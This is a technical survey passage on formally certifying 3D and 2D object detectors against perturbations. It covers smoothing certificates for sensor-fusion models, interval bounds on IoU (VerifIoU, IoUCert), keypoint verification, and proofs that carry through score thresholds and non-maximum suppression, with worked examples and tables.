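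No detector earned a certificate at an IoU of 0.8, and for rotation the certified share falls to zero at a threshold of about 0.6. Much of this is due to the loose bound. Huang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed detectors by trying 6,000 angles and 5,000 distances. Each attack varies only one number, so the search is nearly exhaustive. For rotations of up to 30°, CLOCs kept an IoU of at least 0.5 in 98.4% of scenes under attack, but only 53.2% were certified. MVX-Net kept that IoU in every scene at every distance, but it has no IoU certificate. The detection certificates are much tighter for rotation. CLOCs kept its score above 0.8 in 50.0% of scenes under attack, the same share that was certified.

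The results also depend on the noise level. When Huang and colleagues doubled the rotation noise to 0.5, the share of scenes in which CLOCs had a certified fit for turns of up to 25° rose from 67.7% to 91.9%, but SECOND lost all its certificates for fit.

Some of the published figures contradict one another. The main paper reports that MVX-Net has a certified detection rate of 99.71% for turns of up to 30°, but a detection rate of only 93.55% under attack. The certified rate is a lower bound, so it cannot exceed the rate under attack. The supplementary material lists the same two figures under the higher noise level, so the table above uses the supplementary figures for the lower noise level. For SECOND, the supplementary material reports a certified fit in all 62 scenes for turns of up to 20°, but in none of a subset of 15 of those scenes, so at least one of these results must be wrong.

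Even if the figures were correct, the certificates would describe simulated sensors. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which results in CARLA matched those in the real world, and they list the lack of tests on real vehicles as a limitation. A certificate covers particular inputs, so similar average results are not enough to extend it to real ones. A real image of a car turned by 12° has different lighting and reflections from the simulated image. The proof covers the real image only if that difference, added to the change within the interval, is small compared with the noise.

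### Does a second sensor help?

Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion detectors are more robust than single-sensor ones. Their results support this for the best fusion detector on each test, but not for fusion in general. Camera-only MonoCon has more certified detections under rotation than the fusion detectors CLOCs and MVX-Net, and another fusion detector, FocalsConv, has none over the full range of distances. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv relies heavily on image features, and they note that changing the distance disturbs both sensors at once.

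How SECOND, the lidar-only detector, compares with CLOCs depends on the score threshold. At 0.8, SECOND has no certified detections, so a system using that threshold could drop its boxes even if they fit well. At 0.5, it has certified detections in all scenes for turns of up to 20°, compared with 67.7% of scenes for CLOCs. If SECOND's disputed figures for fit are right, it beats CLOCs on both certificates within that range.

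SECOND dates from 2018, and newer lidar detectors may behave differently. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, point out that the few existing attack studies cover only older models. In their own attacks, detectors that do not start from preset box shapes (anchors) were especially vulnerable.

Other certificates for these sensors cover different changes. *MMCert* (2024) covers attacks that add, delete or modify a limited number of elements in each input. It combines the model's predictions on many random subsets of the inputs. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) calls it the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input. It suits attacks that change a few pixels or laser points, but a turning car moves every point on its surface. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud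 Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2026) certifies point clouds against small ℓ2 changes, but for models that recognize objects without drawing boxes around them.

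## Bounding the overlap with the object by propagating intervals

The guarantees so far apply to smoothed detectors. To get a worst-case guarantee for the network itself, a verifier has to follow the whole perturbation set through the network's layers. *VerifIoU* (Rossetti, 2026) computes such a guarantee in two steps. A standard verifier first uses bound propagation to find a range for each edge of the predicted box. The method then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have with the ground-truth box. If this is at least the required threshold, no image in the perturbation set can bring the IoU below that threshold.

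Elboher and colleagues instead wrote the IoU formula into the network as extra layers, so that one verifier could handle the whole computation. According to Brückner and colleagues, this leads to loose bounds, because the formula contains maximums, minimums and a division. Even when IoU is bounded in a separate step, the bounds depend heavily on how one does the arithmetic.

### Plain intervals and the exact minimum

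Suppose an object's true box has edges at 0 and 100 pixels, both horizontally and vertically. On the clean image, the detector's box matches it exactly, and bound propagation shows that each edge can move by at most 8 pixels. The left and top edges then lie between −8 and 8, and the right and bottom edges between 92 and 108.

Plain interval arithmetic works through the IoU formula one operation at a time and keeps the smallest and largest possible result of each:

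| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the predicted box | 84 × 84 = 7,056 | 116 × 116 = 13,456 |
| Area the two boxes share | 84 × 84 = 7,056 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 |
| Area they cover together | 7,056 + 10,000 − 10,000 = 7,056 | 13,456 + 10,000 − 7,056 = 16,400 |
| IoU | 7,056 / 16,400 = 0.43 | 10,000 / 7,056 = 1.42 |

The lower bound of 0.43 is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the proof fails. The upper bound is above 1, which is impossible for IoU. Both problems arise because the calculation combines values that no single box can have at once. The lower bound, for example, combines the shared area of the smallest box with the total area of the largest one.

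VerifIoU avoids this by computing the IoU of actual boxes. The minimum is always at one of the 16 boxes with every edge at an end of its range, so it is enough to check those, as Chiang and colleagues do after smoothing. The lowest IoU here is 7,056 / 10,000 = 0.71, for the 84 by 84 box inside the object. The largest box has an IoU of 0.74, and a box shifted diagonally by 8 pixels has 0.73. The detector passes comfortably with the same edge ranges that failed before.

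For a square object, let t be the uncertainty of each edge as a share of the object's side. The two lower bounds are then

exact: (1 − 2t)²

plain: (1 − 2t)² / (1 + 8t)

At a threshold of 0.5, the exact bound tolerates an uncertainty of up to 14.6% of the side, and the plain bound only 6.5%.

Exact arithmetic can't help if the ranges are too wide for the object. With the same 8 pixels of uncertainty, a 24-pixel object could get a box of only 8 by 8 pixels, which has an IoU of 64 / 576 = 0.11. Because that box lies within the ranges, the only remedy is to narrow them to about 3.5 pixels either way.

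The verifier can also compute the highest possible IoU by moving each edge of the predicted box as close to the true edge as its range allows. If this IoU is below the threshold, the detector fails on every image in the perturbation set, and the verifier can stop searching for a proof.

The same arithmetic applies when the software changes instead of the image. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) compares a model's predictions before and after implementation, and calculates how much a small difference between them could reduce the overlap with the object. In one dimension, suppose an object runs from 0 to 100 and the original model predicts 0 to 95. If the implemented model's far edge can differ by up to 2, the overlap is at least 93 / 100.

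### What the exact minimum gained in tests

VerifIoU was tested on two small networks, one that locates handwritten digits and one that locates runways. Each outputs only the four edges of a single box, with no confidence scores, and neither uses NMS. The runway network has three convolutional layers and was tested on 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, resized to 256 by 256 pixels.

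The table gives the share of runway boxes certified at an IoU of 0.5. In every row, the edge ranges come from CROWN, a verifier that bounds each neuron with linear functions. "Noise" means any perturbation within an ℓ∞ ball.

| Perturbation | Plain intervals | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise, 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
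| Brightness, 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast, 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast, 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact minimum takes longer to compute than the plain bound, but either takes very little time compared with bound propagation.

The quality of the edge ranges mattered just as much. At a noise level of 0.0004, the exact minimum certified 97.2% of runway boxes with CROWN but only 8.3% with CROWN-IBP, which combines linear functions with plain ranges to reduce computation. Plain ranges alone certified none. They may work better on a network trained to keep its ranges narrow, an approach other researchers have tried for runway detection.

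These perturbations are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and rounding to those steps would remove it. The certificate for noise therefore mainly shows that the method works. A brightness change of 0.008 is about two steps.

Small objects were also harder to certify in the tests. Along one landing approach, with a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU fell as low as 0.34 when the aircraft was too far away. The true runway boxes cover between 70 and 706 pixels. A square box of 70 pixels has sides of about 8.4 pixels, so each edge can move by only about 1.2 pixels.

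### From edges to anchors

Widely used detectors such as YOLOv3 do not output edges directly. They start from anchors, preset box shapes spread over the image, and predict four offsets that move and resize each anchor. SSD, another detector that processes an image in a single pass, uses these formulas for the horizontal direction:

centre = anchor centre + o₁ · v₁ · anchor width

width = anchor width · exp(o₂ · v₂)

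Here o₁ and o₂ are the predicted offsets, and v₁ and v₂ are positive constants. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 replace parts of this calculation with S-shaped curves that keep the centre near its grid cell.

A general-purpose verifier would enclose each of these curves between straight lines, which adds slack before the IoU calculation even begins. IoUCert avoids this by changing variables. Each formula always rises with its offset, so inserting the two ends of an offset's range gives the exact range of the centre or the width. Brückner and colleagues then look for the lowest IoU over the edges themselves, subject to

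2 · smallest centre ≤ left + right ≤ 2 · largest centre

smallest width ≤ right − left ≤ largest width

and two matching conditions for the top and bottom. The curves have disappeared from the problem, and only sums and differences of edges remain.

This can tighten the result considerably. If the centre of the box for the same 100-pixel object can move by 4 pixels in each direction, and the width and height can each change by 8, then every edge can move by 4 + 4 = 8 pixels, because each edge is half the width or height from the centre. A method that uses only the edge ranges must allow for an 84 by 84 box, which gives a minimum overlap of 0.71. But the width and height never fall below 92, so the true minimum is (92/100)² ≈ 0.85.

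The 16 boxes at the ends of the edge ranges no longer suffice, because the conditions may rule some of them out. Plotted against each other, the allowed left and right edges form a tilted rectangle. Brückner and colleagues prove that the extreme IoU values can occur only at certain points of it:

- its four corners;
- up to eight points where a predicted edge coincides with a true edge on the rectangle's border;
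- the point where both predicted edges coincide with the true ones.

That makes 13 points, and the top and bottom edges give another 13. Combining them yields 13 × 13 = 169 boxes. The method discards any that violate the conditions and computes the IoU of the rest. The number of boxes does not depend on the size of the network.

A smaller improvement concerns the leaky ReLUs in YOLOv3, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead of turning them into zero. If a neuron's input could be negative or positive, the verifier has to enclose this function between two straight lines. Earlier work always used the small factor as the slope of the lower line. Brückner and colleagues show that a slope of 1 encloses less area when the input range extends further above zero than below it. With a factor of 0.1 and an input between −2 and 5, the enclosed area shrinks from 15.75 to 6.3.

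### Which candidate will be the answer

Since a perturbation can change which candidate has the highest score, IoUCert finds the highest lower bound on any candidate's score and keeps every candidate whose upper bound reaches it. All the others are certain to lose. For example:

| Candidate | Score range | Lowest IoU | Could it have the top score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.62 | yes |
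| 2 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.55 | yes |
| 3 | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.20 | no |

The highest lower bound on any candidate's score is 0.70. Candidate 3's upper bound is below this, so it can't be selected and its poor overlap doesn't affect the result. Candidates 1 and 2 both have an IoU above 0.5, so the location is certified whichever is selected. If bound propagation had given candidate 3 an upper bound of 0.72, the method would have to include it, and the proof would fail.

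A complete certificate also requires the top score to stay above its threshold and all remaining candidates to have the correct class. If none of the remaining candidates can reach the required IoU, the verifier reports that the detector is not robust. If the result is unclear, the verifier uses branch-and-bound to split the problem and tries again with narrower ranges.

This procedure assumes that the software returns only the top-scoring candidate. Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses no generality for images with one object, because NMS always keeps that candidate. But they acknowledge in their proof that NMS may keep other boxes too, and that keeping only the top one can turn an incorrect output into a correct one. For a detector that returns all its boxes, the certificate therefore guarantees that the top box is good but does not rule out false detections.

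### How far the certificates reached

Brückner and colleagues tested three kinds of detector, each on 50 images. The SSD model has 11.3 million parameters and detects runways in 128 by 128 pixel Google Earth images. The YOLOv3 models do the same at 64 by 64 and 128 by 128. The YOLOv2 model is a simplified version from the 2023 verification competition, trained on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC. For the runway detectors, they chose only images that the model already handled correctly.

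Each cell gives the number of images certified, followed by the average time per image:

| Detector | Brightness 0.1 | Brightness 0.3 | Brightness 0.5 | Contrast 0.1 | Contrast 0.3 | Contrast 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 40, 731 s | 9, 458 s | 0, 222 s | 42, 359 s | 30, 886 s | 14, 743 s |
| YOLOv2 | 47, 24 s | 28, 39 s | 4, 10 s | 50, 9 s | 48, 33 s | 36, 36 s |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | 50, 20 s | 50, 56 s | 47, 90 s | 50, 16 s | 50, 39 s | 49, 59 s |
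| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | 50, 191 s | 42, 381 s | 40, 593 s | 50, 168 s | 43, 350 s | 40, 429 s |

Almost all the uncertified images are real failures. The verifier ran out of time on only three queries in the table, all for SSD at a brightness change of 0.5. For every other query, it either proved the detector safe or found a counterexample. This is a large advantage over the smoothing certificates, which leave a wide gap between what they guarantee and what attacks achieve. Run times often peak at medium perturbations, because small ones are easy to prove safe and large ones quickly yield a counterexample.

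The YOLOv3 models were even more robust to motion blur. For the 128 by 128 model, the verifier certified 49 of 50 images at the highest level of horizontal blur, and 44 to 48 for the three other blur directions tested. This model was more accurate than the 64 by 64 model on clean images (an AP of 71.2% against 40.9%, averaged over IoU thresholds), but it was generally more vulnerable to brightness and contrast changes.

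Some of the largest perturbations do not correspond to real photographs. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a camera image brightened by 1.0 would be completely white. Yet the verifier certified 28 of the 50 runway images at that level for the smaller YOLOv3 model. The brightened images probably keep pixel values above 1, which a camera would cut off, so the runway remains visible in the input. At a contrast change of 1.0, the verifier certified no images for either YOLOv3 model, although it certified 49 for the smaller one at 0.8. This is probably because the set of perturbed images at 1.0 includes one multiplied by zero, which is entirely black.

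None of the IoUCert tests covers noise that varies freely from pixel to pixel. VerifIoU certified networks against such noise, but the networks were much smaller and the noise was below the level at which an image file rounds pixel values.

### Why tighter bounds saved so little time

Brückner and colleagues also ran VerifIoU's method for bounding IoU inside their own verifier. In a test on SSD with a brightness change of 0.02, their IoU bounds were on average between 51% and 65% tighter than VerifIoU's. The choice of method had little effect on the whole verification, and run times across the SSD and YOLOv2 tests changed by no more than about 5% in either direction.

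The reason is a trade-off inside branch-and-bound. Suppose the looser method explores n cases and the tighter method avoids s of them. The time saved is

s × (cost of a case) − n × (extra cost of the tighter bound)

For SSD at a brightness change of 0.1, the tighter bounds reduced the average number of cases from 2,103 to 2,027 and the average time from 739 to 731 seconds. At a change of 0.05, the number of cases fell from 1,236 to 1,192, but the time rose from 390 to 405 seconds.

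The researchers measured tightness over all candidate boxes, but only those that could have the top score affect the outcome, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Branch-and-bound also compensates for loose bounds by narrowing the ranges until either method succeeds. VerifIoU's own tests used a single pass, so a loose IoU bound there meant no certificate.

A simpler change to the network did much more. Detectors such as YOLOv3 normally shrink their internal images by max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. A perturbation can change which value is largest, so the verifier has to approximate or split into cases. Brückner and colleagues used average pooling instead, which is linear and needs no approximation. They measured the difference with two YOLOv3 models at 64 by 64 pixels, stopping each query after 1,800 seconds:

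| Perturbation | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.1 | 50 certified, 20 s | 41 certified, 970 s |
| Brightness 0.5 | 47 certified, 90 s | 0 certified, 1,620 s |
| Contrast 0.3 | 50 certified, 39 s | 6 certified, 1,751 s |
| Horizontal blur 0.5 | 50 certified, 32 s | 49 certified, 637 s |

Most of the max-pooling model's missing certificates are due to timeouts, so it may be just as robust. Average pooling lowered AP only slightly, from 41.7% to 40.9%. But getting this speed requires training a new detector, because a proof about the average-pooling model does not apply to an existing detector with max pooling.

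Every certificate also covers only one object per image, and the images are small. The street image, at 640 by 640 pixels, has 25 times as many pixels as IoUCert's largest input. Brückner and colleagues note that newer YOLO models contain parts that are still hard to verify, such as attention layers and anchor-free prediction heads. Liu and colleagues' sampling-based certificates scale to larger detectors, but the IoUCert paper calls them unsound.

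Both methods also keep the true box fixed while the image changes. Rossetti points out that this makes sense for brightness or noise, but not for a rotation, shift or change of scale, which moves the object. If the image shifts 40 pixels sideways, a perfect detector shifts its box by the same amount. For an object 100 pixels wide, the shifted box has an IoU of 60 / 140 = 0.43 with the original true box and fails. A sound test would move the true box with the image. After a rotation, an upright rectangle also no longer fits the object closely, so Rossetti suggests tracing the object's outline with a polygon instead.

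### What separate ranges throw away

Like the smoothing certificates, VerifIoU treats the four edges as if they could move independently, and IoUCert does the same with the four offsets. Both methods ignore how these values depend on each other, so their bounds may include boxes that no single perturbed image could produce.

Set-based reachability preserves some of these links. It describes a set of images as one central image plus a weighted sum of others, with limits on the weights, instead of using separate ranges. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) propagates such sets through a convolutional network, either exactly or with over-approximation. If the box's left and right edges depend on the same weight, the final set still shows that they move together. This takes more computation than propagating intervals. *NNV* (2020), which describes a tool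 that uses these sets, reports that ReLUs and max pooling take up most of the time, while average pooling is efficient. Other researchers have since applied set-based reachability to object detectors, but Brückner and colleagues say that those researchers tested it only on toy models.

Requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 limits all four edges jointly. Replacing this requirement with a separate limit for each edge can also lose the links between them. To guarantee the same IoU, every edge of a 100-pixel box would have to stay within 14.6 pixels of its correct position. A box with one edge 20 pixels too far in would then fail, although its IoU is 0.80.

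This can matter a lot in keypoint detection. A keypoint detector marks specific points on an object, such as the nose and wingtips of an aircraft, and other software uses them to work out the object's position and orientation. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) studied a network that finds 23 points on a parked aircraft in 64-by-64-pixel images. Earlier work had checked each point separately. Luo and Liu instead used a linear approximation to convert the largest acceptable error in the aircraft's position and orientation into joint limits on all 23 points.

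The network produces one heatmap per keypoint and places the keypoint where the heatmap is highest. For each perturbation set, a verifier computes a set containing every group of heatmaps the network could produce, again described by shared weights. Luo and Liu then search this set for heatmaps whose peaks violate the joint limits, using a mixed-integer linear program, which combines linear conditions with yes-or-no choices. If there are none, the network is certified for that perturbation set. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the real network may never produce the heatmaps the program found.

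Each perturbation set contains every blend of an airport image with up to four versions of it that have people or vehicles pasted in. The next table is for one pasted object that does not overlap the aircraft. A tolerance of 1 allows an error of up to 10° in each angle and up to 4, 4 and 20 metres in the three directions, and smaller tolerances reduce these limits in proportion.

| Tolerance | Joint check | Separate check | Passed random tests |
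|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 199 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| 0.5 | 196 of 198 | 0 of 198 | 198 of 198 |
| 0.2 | 136 of 190 | 0 of 190 | 190 of 190 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 97 | 0 of 97 | 86 of 97 |

At a tolerance of 0.5, the separate check certified nothing, although nearly every image was safe. The last column counts images that passed 100 random tests, so it is an upper limit on what any sound method could certify. At a tolerance of 0.1, the joint check also falls far short of this limit. Luo and Liu attribute the gap to slack in the set of heatmaps.

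Images are harder to certify when objects cover part of the aircraft. With four such objects and a tolerance of 0.5, the joint check certified 59 of 126 images and took 253 seconds on average. The separate check averaged 78 seconds but again certified none. Checking would take much longer without a preliminary step to remove pixels that cannot be the peak. For images without overlap, this step cuts the number of yes-or-no choices from about 94,000 to about 50.

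The program accepts only linear limits, but IoU multiplies widths by heights, so applying the program to bounding boxes would first mean replacing the IoU requirement with linear conditions strict enough to guarantee it. These conditions would reject some acceptable boxes, but they could still let edges compensate for one another in ways that four separate limits do not.

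## Carrying the guarantee through score thresholds and non-maximum suppression

Even if a candidate box stays close to an object under every perturbation, the score threshold or NMS can still remove it from the detector's final list. Smoothing treats both filters as part of a black box, and IoUCert avoids most of NMS by returning only the top-scoring candidate. A proof about an ordinary detector that reports several objects must account for both filters directly.

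### Keeping one score above the threshold

The simplest property concerns scores. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a YOLO benchmark from the competition. The network is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. It divides each 52 × 52 pixel image into a 13 × 13 grid of cells and proposes five boxes per cell, or 845 in total. The property holds if at least one box still predicts the same object, with a score above a preset threshold, on every image in the perturbation set.

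A guarantee that at least one candidate passes the threshold can hold even when each candidate can fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.25, and a brightness change t between −0.1 and 0.1 gives one candidate a score of 0.3 + t and its neighbour a score of 0.3 − t. Either score can fall to 0.2, so a verifier that checks candidates one at a time certifies neither. But the higher of the two scores never drops below 0.3. The competition's format allows for this because a counterexample here must be a single image on which every suitable candidate fails, and no value of t produces such an image.

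Fewer than half of the participating teams voted for this benchmark, so it counted only towards the competition's extended track. According to the teams' own descriptions, only two of the seven tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, entered it. Brückner and colleagues also point out that the competition's queries target specific anchor boxes and class predictions, not the whole detection pipeline. A tool could prove the property for a candidate that NMS then deletes.

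### Adding overlap and class

Elboher and colleagues take the position of the box into account. They count an object as missed if no predicted box of any class has an IoU above τ with it, and as misclassified if no predicted box has both enough overlap and the right class.

Verifiers generally cannot handle division by an uncertain number, so the added layers do not compute the IoU itself. They compute

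z = shared area − τ · combined area

which is positive exactly when the IoU exceeds τ. For the pedestrian in the street image, whose box is 4 pixels too far left, the shared area is 36 × 120 = 4,320 and the combined area 44 × 120 = 5,280. At a threshold of 0.5, z is 1,680, so the box passes. Brückner and colleagues list division among the reasons why this encoding gives loose bounds, but this step removes the division. The shared area still multiplies an uncertain width by an uncertain height, which the verifier has to approximate.

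Elboher and colleagues check overlap and class separately to rule out misclassification. Separate checks are enough because their networks output exactly one box for one object. If a network output several boxes, one could have the right position and another the right class, and both checks would pass although no box had both. Elboher and colleagues leave post-processing and multiple objects to future work.

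They tested networks with two or three convolutional layers on images of handwritten digits, runways and traffic signs, 64 to 224 pixels wide. The next table compares their encoding, run in α,β-CROWN, with the best interval method they tested, which combines CROWN-IBP with the exact IoU minimum.

| Test | Method | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Encoded IoU | 183 | 240 | 257 |
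| Digits | Interval method | 240 | 0 | 440 |
| Runways | Encoded IoU | 135 | 259 | 286 |
| Runways | Interval method | 263 | 0 | 457 |

The encoding produced fewer certificates than the interval method, and it settled more cases only because α,β-CROWN also searches for counterexamples. The runway figures contain an error, since the paper's text gives 434 settled cases and its table gives 394. The table's row for the encoding also totals 40 fewer cases than the row for the interval method, so the table probably omits 40 settled cases. Even if all 40 were certified, the interval method would still have more certificates.

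Many of the runway failures may not be caused by perturbations, because the network's average IoU on clean images is only 0.52 and it probably fails on many of them at a threshold of 0.5. The threshold also had a large effect on the traffic sign results. With noise of up to 0.01 per colour value, the number of counterexamples among 100 images rose from 4 at a threshold of 0.5 to 28 at 0.6 and 58 at 0.7.

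### How a good box disappears

As with the pedestrian's two candidates earlier, NMS can delete a good box, even one whose position, class and score are all certified. Suppose two candidates have the right class and size for an object 100 pixels wide, but A is 11 pixels too far right and B is 43 pixels too far right. A has an IoU of 89/111 = 0.80 with the object, and B has 57/143 = 0.40. Their IoU with each other is 68/132 = 0.52.

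Neither box moves under perturbation, but the scores change. A's score ranges from 0.70 to 0.80 and B's from 0.65 to 0.75. A always fits the object well, and its score stays far above a score threshold of 0.25. But on an image where A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.74, NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps B and deletes A. The final list then contains only B, whose IoU with the object is 0.40, so the detector misses the object.

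The two score ranges aren't enough to determine whether B outranks A on any perturbed image. B's score could always be exactly 0.05 below A's, which would produce the same two ranges, but B would never outrank A. A verifier could check this by bounding the difference between the two scores, as it does for a classifier's margin.

### Three rules that define the output

NMS runs as a loop, which is awkward to reason about. Liu and colleagues replace the loop with three rules that the output of NMS must satisfy. Let ι be the score threshold and η the NMS threshold.

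1. Every box in the output has a score of at least ι.
2. If a candidate has a score of at least ι but is not in the output, then the output contains a box of the same class that overlaps it with an IoU of at least η and scores at least as high.
3. Any two boxes of the same class in the output have an IoU below η.

If no two scores are equal, only one list satisfies all three rules. The highest-scoring candidate of each class must be in it, because rule 2 permits a deletion only if some box in the output scores at least as high. Each remaining candidate, taken in descending order of score, stays unless its overlap with a box already kept is η or more. A proof can therefore use the rules and ignore the order of the software's steps.

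### A box that only good boxes can delete

Liu and colleagues look for a candidate that is safe in a particular sense. Given a set of possible network outputs, a candidate belongs to the safe set if two conditions hold for every output:

- it has the right class, a score of at least ι and an IoU of at least τ with the object;
- no candidate of the same class that overlaps the object by less than τ could delete it, which would take a score of at least ι, a score no lower than the safe candidate's, and an IoU of at least η with it.

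If the safe set contains at least one candidate, the detector always finds the object. For any output in the set, NMS either keeps or deletes the safe candidate. If NMS keeps it, that box matches the object. If NMS deletes it, then by rule 2 the final list contains a box of the same class that overlaps it strongly and scores at least as high. By the second condition, this box cannot be bad, so it also matches the object.

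The safe candidate doesn't have to survive suppression. In the street image, two candidates fit the parked car, and one sometimes deleting the other doesn't affect this property. In the new example, the safe set is empty at a threshold of 0.5 because A fails the second condition due to B, and B fits too poorly to meet the first.

The detector may always find the object even when the safe set is empty. Suppose a third box always outranks B and removes it, but barely overlaps A. B then cannot suppress A, but the condition still counts it as able to. The method also requires a single candidate to qualify under every perturbation, so it fails when different candidates qualify under different perturbations, as in the example with the scores 0.3 + t and 0.3 − t.

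To find safe candidates, Liu and colleagues calculate two numbers for each. The first is the candidate's lowest possible IoU with the object, set to zero if its class could be wrong or its score too low. The second is the lowest possible IoU between the object and any box that could delete the candidate, or 1 if there is no such box. The smaller number is the candidate's guaranteed overlap, and the detector's guarantee is the largest of these overlaps.

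| Candidate | Own lowest IoU | Lowest IoU of a box that could delete it | Guaranteed IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A, if B's score never exceeds 0.69 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

With the original ranges, the detector guarantees an IoU of only 0.40. If B's score cannot reach A's, the guarantee rises to 0.80.

Real boxes also move, so each entry requires an optimization over the ranges for position, size, score and class. Liu and colleagues solve this problem, which has quadratic constraints and binary variables, with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Like Elboher and colleagues, they avoid dividing the two areas. They guess a value for the minimum IoU, use the solver to check whether the true minimum is higher, and repeat, halving the remaining interval each time until it is shorter than 0.00001, which takes 17 steps. Most candidates cannot affect the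 object and are discarded beforehand, so checking one object takes 4.9 seconds on average.

The published pseudocode for this step does not quite match the definition. It sorts candidates into those that certainly have the object's class and those that may or may not have it, then tests the first group only against the second. Implemented as written, it would never test A against B, because both certainly have the right class, so it would wrongly certify A. This may only be an error in the write-up, since the definition and the proof do cover boxes like B.

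### Estimating the ranges from samples

The NMS check needs a range for every number the network outputs. For a 640 by 640 image and COCO's 80 classes, the network outputs 25,200 candidates with 85 numbers each, which requires about 2.1 million ranges. Bound propagation would need too much memory, so Liu and colleagues estimate the ranges by running the detector on randomly perturbed inputs.

The method first records how far each output number strays from its value on the clean image across 30,000 perturbed images. It then uses another 5,000 perturbed images to find the smallest factor by which to multiply all these distances so that the resulting ranges also cover the new outputs. If one score strayed by 0.02 and one edge by 3 pixels in the first batch, and the factor is 1.1, the ranges become ±0.022 and ±3.3 pixels.

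The first batch only sets the relative widths of the ranges and carries no guarantee. The second has to estimate a single number, so its size does not depend on how many outputs the network has. For the ranges to contain a share 1 − α of all outputs with confidence 1 − β, the second batch needs at least

2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

samples. Liu and colleagues set α and β to 0.0099, which requires 2,007 samples. The 5,000 they use are more than enough.

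"Contain" here means that all 2.1 million numbers lie within their ranges at once. The NMS check is a deterministic proof that covers every such output, so it needs no further sampling. If the check succeeds, then with 99% confidence, the detector finds the object for at least 99% of random perturbations.

### Removing outputs the network never produces

When the check fails, the solver returns a suspect output that lies within the ranges but violates the conditions. The network may never produce this output. In the example where B's score is always 0.05 below A's, the suspect output could give B the higher score.

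Liu and colleagues estimate how far the suspect lies from the nearest output the network can produce. If the distance is at most 0.01, they report the object as unsafe. Otherwise, they cut a ball of that radius around the suspect out of the ranges and run the NMS check again. If the check still fails after the allowed number of rounds, they also report the object as unsafe, although this only means they found no proof.

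The distance to the nearest sampled output would be too large a radius. In a space with two million dimensions, samples rarely come close to any given point, even one that the network can reach. The method therefore shrinks the radius to

(B − C(A − B)) / (1 + 2C)

or to zero if this is negative. Here A and B are the largest and smallest distances from the suspect to 2,000 fresh samples. C describes how the network's outputs lie relative to one another. To estimate it, the method takes 3,000 sampled outputs, measures the distance from each to ten others, and divides the smallest distance by the gap between the largest and the smallest. The largest of these 3,000 ratios is C.

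For example, if C is 2 and the suspect's distances from the samples range from 26 to 30, the radius is (26 − 2 × 4) / 5 = 3.6. The method removes only a ball of this radius, although none of the real outputs sampled was closer than 26.

Each round of refinement can discard up to another 0.99% of real outputs and adds about one percentage point to the chance that the final statement is wrong. Liu and colleagues use one round, which lowers the guarantee to 98% of perturbations at 98% confidence. They need 37,000 samples per object, 35,000 for the ranges and 2,000 for the radius. The samples for C come from those already drawn. Refinement raised the guaranteed IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model and the noise.

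### Results on full-size detectors

Liu and colleagues tested medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 COCO images with 527 objects. They added uniform noise of up to 1/255 or 2/255 to every colour value. They used a score threshold of 0.25 and an NMS threshold of 0.45. To check the certificates, they ran each detector on a million further perturbations per object. The table shows results for four of the eight models at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

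| Model | Noise | Robust objects in the million-run test | Share of these certified | Share of certified objects that were robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 1/255 | 390 | 94.9% | 98.9% |
| YOLO11x | 2/255 | 379 | 85.2% | 99.4% |
| YOLOv8x | 1/255 | 385 | 95.1% | 100.0% |
| YOLOv8x | 2/255 | 370 | 89.7% | 99.7% |
| YOLOv5x | 1/255 | 387 | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| YOLOv5x | 2/255 | 372 | 90.6% | 99.7% |
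| YOLOv3 | 1/255 | 374 | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| YOLOv3 | 2/255 | 365 | 85.8% | 100.0% |

Across the eight models, the method certified between 85.2% and 97.3% of the robust objects, and at least 98.6% of its certificates were for robust objects. The models are the kind of detectors people use in practice, and they were tested on full-size images.

For YOLO11x at the lower noise level, the percentages correspond to 374 certificates, of which 4 were for objects that failed the million-run test. These failures do not necessarily contradict the guarantee. If one failure in a million runs was enough to fail the test, the 4 certificates may still be correct, because each allows up to 2% of perturbations to hide the object. At 98% confidence, a few certificates among hundreds may also be wrong.

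The low rate of false certificates is less impressive than it looks. For YOLO11x, 137 objects were not robust at the lower noise level, and doubling the noise raised this number only to 148. The detector probably misses most of these objects even on the clean image, so a simple method could also avoid certifying them.

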